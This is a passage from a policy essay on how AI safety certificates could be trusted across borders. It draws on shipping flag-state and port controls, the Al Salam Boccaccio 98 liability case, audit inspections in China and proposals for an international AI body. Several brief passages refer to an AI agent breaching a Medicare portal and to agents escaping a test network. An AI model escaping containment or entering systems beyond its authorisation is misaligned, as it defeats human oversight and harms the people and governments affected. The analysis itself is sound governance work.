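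Australia might find it easier to win a complaint that the United States failed to warn it about the breach than one about the intrusion itself. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice based the duty to warn other states of a known danger on "elementary considerations of humanity". That case concerned mines that killed sailors, so the comparison with a computer breach is far from exact. Australia would also have to show that American officials knew about the breach before OpenAI reported it.

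The FRONTIER Act could make that much easier to prove, because it might have required OpenAI to report the breach to the Commerce Department almost four weeks before the company emailed Australia. If the department had then kept the report to itself, the United States would have had to explain why. A government that requires developers and certifiers to report dangers should therefore decide in advance who will warn the countries at risk.

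## How can a certificate issued in one country be trusted in another?

A government can warn other countries only about dangers that somebody has found, but it may prefer certifiers that don't search thoroughly. Lenient certifiers attract AI developers, who bring jobs and tax revenue, while people abroad bear much of the risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country attracts a developer by licensing certifiers that approve almost anything. The country gains $50 million a year in taxes, but the weak checks add $500 million a year to the expected harm from the developer's models. Only 5 percent of that harm, or $25 million, falls on the country itself, so it comes out $25 million ahead while other countries bear the remaining $475 million. A rival country can then win the developer back by offering even easier checks. Certifiers within one country may also compete to be lenient, but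 a national regulator can stop them, whereas no international regulator has the authority to stop countries from doing the same.

Frontier developers can't easily move to a country with laxer rules, because they need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and scarce engineers. Moving only their riskiest training runs would be easier. A large country might also apply its rules leniently to its own developers to keep them ahead of foreign rivals.

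Other countries can accept certificates only from governments they trust, inspect foreign systems themselves, or have an international body judge each country's oversight. Shipping combines all three approaches.

### How does shipping do it?

A merchant ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies, and that country, the flag state, must make sure the ship is safe. The owner chooses the flag, so a Greek company can register its ships in Liberia and pay Liberia a fee, even if the ships never go there.

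*LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), a judgment of the EU's highest court, describes how states use private certifiers in shipping. The SOLAS Convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, lets a flag state hand its inspections to private classification societies. A shipowner first gets a society to certify that the ship meets the society's own technical rules. A society, often the same one, then issues a second certificate on the flag state's behalf, confirming that the ship meets the treaty's requirements.

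SOLAS gives these certifiers more power than the FRONTIER Act would give an IVO. A flag state must allow the society to require repairs. If a ship is unsafe, the society must make sure it gets fixed. If it doesn't, the society should withdraw the certificate and tell the flag state. The flag state must still "fully guarantee" that the inspections are complete and efficient. But a small country may register thousands of ships without having the staff, or much desire, to check on the societies.

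Foreign ports provide a second check. Port officials normally accept a valid certificate, but they can board a ship and detain it if it looks dangerous. Governments in Europe and the North Atlantic share their inspection results and publish a ranking of flags based on how often their ships are detained. Ships with badly ranked flags face more inspections, so shipowners who choose a lenient flag lose time and money. The same governments also rank the classification societies.

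There is some evidence that this works. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008) and found that ships had 63 percent fewer reported deficiencies at their next inspection. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because inspectors tend to pick ships in unusually bad condition. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for owners worldwide, have also long ranked among the better flags in European rankings. Countries that compete for foreign shipowners don't have to become lenient if the ports their customers use are strict.

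### The ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*

The system failed badly in the Red Sea in February 2006, when a ferry caught fire and capsized on its way from Saudi Arabia to Egypt. Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation's *Judgment No 28180-20* (2020) puts the death toll at 1,097. Most of the roughly 1,400 people on board were migrant workers or pilgrims returning from Mecca. The ship flew Panama's flag, and its registered owner was a Panamanian company with Egyptian capital. Rina, a classification society based in Genoa, had certified the ship.

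The crew used water to fight the fire, and the ship began to lean to the right. The captain filled ballast tanks on the left to balance it. On most ships, any overflow from those tanks would have gone into the sea, but on this one it went into the garage. The ship leaned even further and sank.

Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Rina in Genoa. Rina replied that it had acted for Panama, and that one country's courts can't judge another country's sovereign acts. The EU court held that working for a state isn't enough to give a company the state's immunity. Rina had a commercial contract with the shipowner and only checked whether the ship met the requirements, while Panama kept the power to choose and interpret them. Rina could withdraw a certificate, but the resulting ban on sailing came from the law. The EU court left the final decision to the Italian courts. Lloyd's List's *Compensation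 claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules* reports that the Italian Supreme Court let the case go ahead later in 2020.

Three experts appointed by the Genoa court concluded that Rina had been negligent and had probably issued some of the ship's certificates improperly. They thought better checks would most likely have reduced the risk, but that nobody could prove they would have prevented the accident (Preve, 2024, *Negligence by Rina*).

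The court nevertheless held Rina liable in October 2026 and ordered it to pay more than €60 million to about 700 relatives. Genova24's *Naufragio del traghetto Boccaccio, il tribunale di Genova condanna il Rina* (2026) reports that the judge relied heavily on Rina's failure to point out where the ballast water would overflow, which gave the captain reason to believe that filling the tanks would help. The judge also listed 22 other kinds of negligence, including a failure to check safety drills. This was a court of first instance, so a higher court could still change the result.

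The relatives waited more than 20 years, and they got a hearing only because the certifier's home courts were willing to judge the certifier. Foreign victims of an AI system might not get that far, because an IVO's home courts would be American and the FRONTIER Act would give it near-total immunity there. An AI certifier might also have a better claim than Rina to share a foreign state's immunity. Rina checked a ship against rules that Panama had chosen, whereas an IVO might have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. A government that delegates such decisions should therefore make the certifier waive any immunity in foreign courts as a condition of its licence.

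### Accepting each other's certificates

Under *mutual recognition*, two governments agree to accept certificates or test results from each other's systems. Australia, for example, could let a certifier in Seoul test models against Australian rules, which would require trusting only the certifier's competence. Or it could accept any model that had passed under Korean rules, which would also mean accepting Korea's view of how much risk people should tolerate.

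Before two governments could accept each other's certificates, each would have to find out how the other approves and supervises its certifiers. It would then publish a list of the certifiers it accepts, keep the right to remove any of them, and promise to tell its partner whenever a certifier withdraws a certificate. This can take a long time even between friendly governments. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but American officials didn't finish assessing the inspectorates of all the EU countries until 2019.

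A shared minimum standard makes it easier for countries to recognise each other's certificates, because they can do so without approving of each other's whole system of government. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of China, which accepts a foreign flight crew licence only if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

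AI has no equivalent minimum yet. Until it does, countries would do better to recognise each other's evidence than each other's verdicts. Suppose an American certifier finds that an agent escaped from a test network in three of 100 attempts. That result is as useful to Australia as to the United States, even if only Australia considers three escapes too many. But Australia would need the full report, which the FRONTIER Act gives only to the Commerce Department and the developer.

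Recognizing a foreign certificate shouldn't stop a country from repeating the tests, because a second team might find a danger in an AI system that the first one missed. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which oversees an international certification system for electrical equipment, forbids duplicate testing so that governments can't use it to obstruct imports. That rule makes sense for a plug, which should behave the same way in every laboratory, but not for AI.

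### Inspecting foreign companies

A country that doesn't trust foreign certificates can send its own inspectors, but getting them admitted is difficult. The history of American audit inspections in China shows how a government can use access to its own market as leverage to get them in.

After the Enron scandal, US law required accounting firms anywhere in the world that audit companies listed in the United States to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. China refused to allow these inspections for more than a decade, citing state secrets and sovereignty. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York with auditors that the board couldn't inspect.

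Congress changed the incentives in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would ban trading in a company's shares if the board couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete audit papers and interview staff. The board's inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December it announced that it had finally obtained full access. In May 2023 it reported that in seven of the eight audits it had examined at two firms, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions.

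The inspections were worth having, and China allowed them when its companies were about to lose something valuable. The board wanted to inspect the companies' auditors, but the threat to the companies' own shares gave China a reason to agree.

An AI regulator could use the same method. OpenAI wasn't selling the model that entered the Medicare portal, but it does sell ChatGPT in Australia. A law could require the company to let inspectors examine its internal agents as well if it wants to keep selling there. Australia's market is much smaller than America's, so OpenAI might leave rather than comply. A group of countries that shared inspectors and inspection results, as port states do, would be harder to refuse.

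Secrets are a bigger obstacle in AI than in accounting. An audit file may contain sensitive information about a company's customers, but a copy of a frontier model's weights would give a rival most of what it wanted. The United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials examine those weights, or the security measures protecting them. Inspectors could look at some material on the developer's premises without taking copies, but they would still learn things, such as a new training method.

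### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues, who include two Microsoft employees, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would do most of the inspecting of developers, and the IAIO would check whether those regulators do their job. The proposal covers civilian AI but not systems that governments build for military or intelligence work.

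The process would start with an agreement on minimum standards. These might require a country to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The IAIO would then examine whether the country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. A country with good laws but too few inspectors should fail. The IAIO might copy the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering and judges countries partly by whether their rules achieve 11 practical outcomes.

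Certification would matter because certified countries would refuse to import goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries advanced chips and other things needed to build AI. Trager and colleagues argue that international trade law would probably allow these restrictions, since it has exceptions for safety and national security.

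In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits countries' oversight and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if that country doesn't meet ICAO standards. ICAO can't enforce these standards itself, but the risk of losing American routes gives countries and their airlines a reason to comply.

Trager and colleagues point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. This shows that safety and strong international rules can go together, but not how much ICAO contributed, because aircraft also became far more reliable. Countries' compliance with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in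 2022, but compliance doesn't measure how much money criminals still launder.

### Who would join, and who would enforce it?

Countries with leading developers would gain some protection from careless rivals, and their own regulators could keep foreign inspectors away from companies' secrets. Poorer countries would keep their access to AI products and chips. If they couldn't afford a regulator, they could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, though they would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

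Members might be tempted to leave enforcement to others, because a country that cuts off trade with an offender loses business while all the members share the benefit. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Enforcement would then be automatic unless members agreed to stop it. But governments would find such a strict agreement harder to accept, and if a big market left, others might follow.

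The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. A ban on selling access to the model itself would be easier to enforce, because there are few large developers to watch.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes instead that an international agency certify national rules for frontier AI, and that countries without a certificate be unable to import the most advanced chips. This is probably the more practical threat, because chips have to be physically shipped and only one to three companies control many steps in their production. Belfield acknowledges that it would lose force if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power.

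Both schemes would work best against a small country that tries to attract developers with easy certificates, and worst against the United States and China. Each of these two has frontier developers and a market that other countries would struggle to give up, and each might suspect the international body of spying for the other. Trager and colleagues recognise that powerful countries have conflicting interests and mention a "club" of friendly governments as an alternative. A club could start sooner and share more secrets, but it would have less influence over countries outside it.

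The table compares the three remedies.

| Remedy | What a government has to trust | What gives it force | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Foreign certifiers and the officials who supervise them | Either side can stop accepting certificates | Countries disagree about acceptable risk |
| Inspection by the importing country | Its own inspectors | Access to its market | Secrets, and too little power for small markets |
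| International certification of countries | The international body's judgment | Trade restrictions by all members | The most powerful countries may refuse to join |

### What existed for AI by December 2026?

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to use an AI summit to start the process and agree on its structure within six months. Governments have held several summits since, but they haven't created an IAIO, and no country's trade depends on an international certificate for its AI oversight.

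The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a shared technical body. Its guidance on automated tests helps public institutes compare their methods. Belfield hoped that the network, then under a different name, would grow into an international agency that monitors compliance. So far it has no power to inspect developers or judge its members' regulators, and China isn't a member. Its work is still useful because countries need to understand each other's tests before they can sensibly exchange results.

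The EU has gone furthest in law. Under the AI Act, a certifier from outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the certifier meets the requirements for European certifiers or an equivalent standard. Notified bodies don't examine general-purpose models. For these, the EU acts more like a port state, because its AI Office can examine any such model that a foreign company puts on the EU market.

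After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped agent, but neither country has agreed to accept the other's certificates or inspectors.

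### Can private certifiers get around governments?

Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators licensed in several countries could oversee AI across borders before governments agree on common standards.

Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (2026), gives reasons to doubt that private bodies could establish this trust alone. She argues that private organisations take part in global governance only when states allow them to, and that states can withdraw that permission. In her most relevant example, professional accounting associations from ten countries set up a private board to write international accounting standards, and by 2010 more than 100 countries had adopted them. But as the standards gained legal force, critics objected that the board was accountable to nobody outside business. It then became a public-private hybrid, with a new monitoring board under state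 control.

AI certifiers could expect similar treatment. Developing countries have often resisted giving foreign companies and charities more influence in international bodies, because they expect to lose influence themselves. They might reasonably ask why a firm in California, paid by Californian developers, should decide which risks are acceptable in Kenya. Authoritarian governments tend to distrust independent private organisations, although China encourages its companies to join international standards bodies. Daugirdas also points to the United States, where the Defense Department objected to the limits Anthropic had placed on the use of its AI and designated the company a supply chain risk, with an official explaining that Anthropic doesn't get to "make the rules".

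Her argument is convincing about certificates. If Kenya doesn't recognise an American certifier, that certifier's certificates have no legal effect there. But states have much less control over the systems themselves. An AI agent can reach a Kenyan server over the internet whether or not Kenya has approved its certifier, and a small country's refusal may not matter much to a company that earns little there.

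Openly released weights weaken a government's control even more. If a developer in a lenient country trains a dangerous model and publishes the weights, another country can forbid its companies to sell products based on the model, but nobody can recall the copies. Port inspections work because ships have to come into port, but people can download weights without passing through a similar checkpoint. Restrictions on chips would also do little once the weights were public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

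Other countries need to see the evidence before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. The home regulator could share the certifier's main findings with foreign public institutes, withholding details that would help an attacker, and give them, say, 30 days to respond. The institutes could be useful even without a veto, since one of them might know of a danger that the certifier hadn't tested for.
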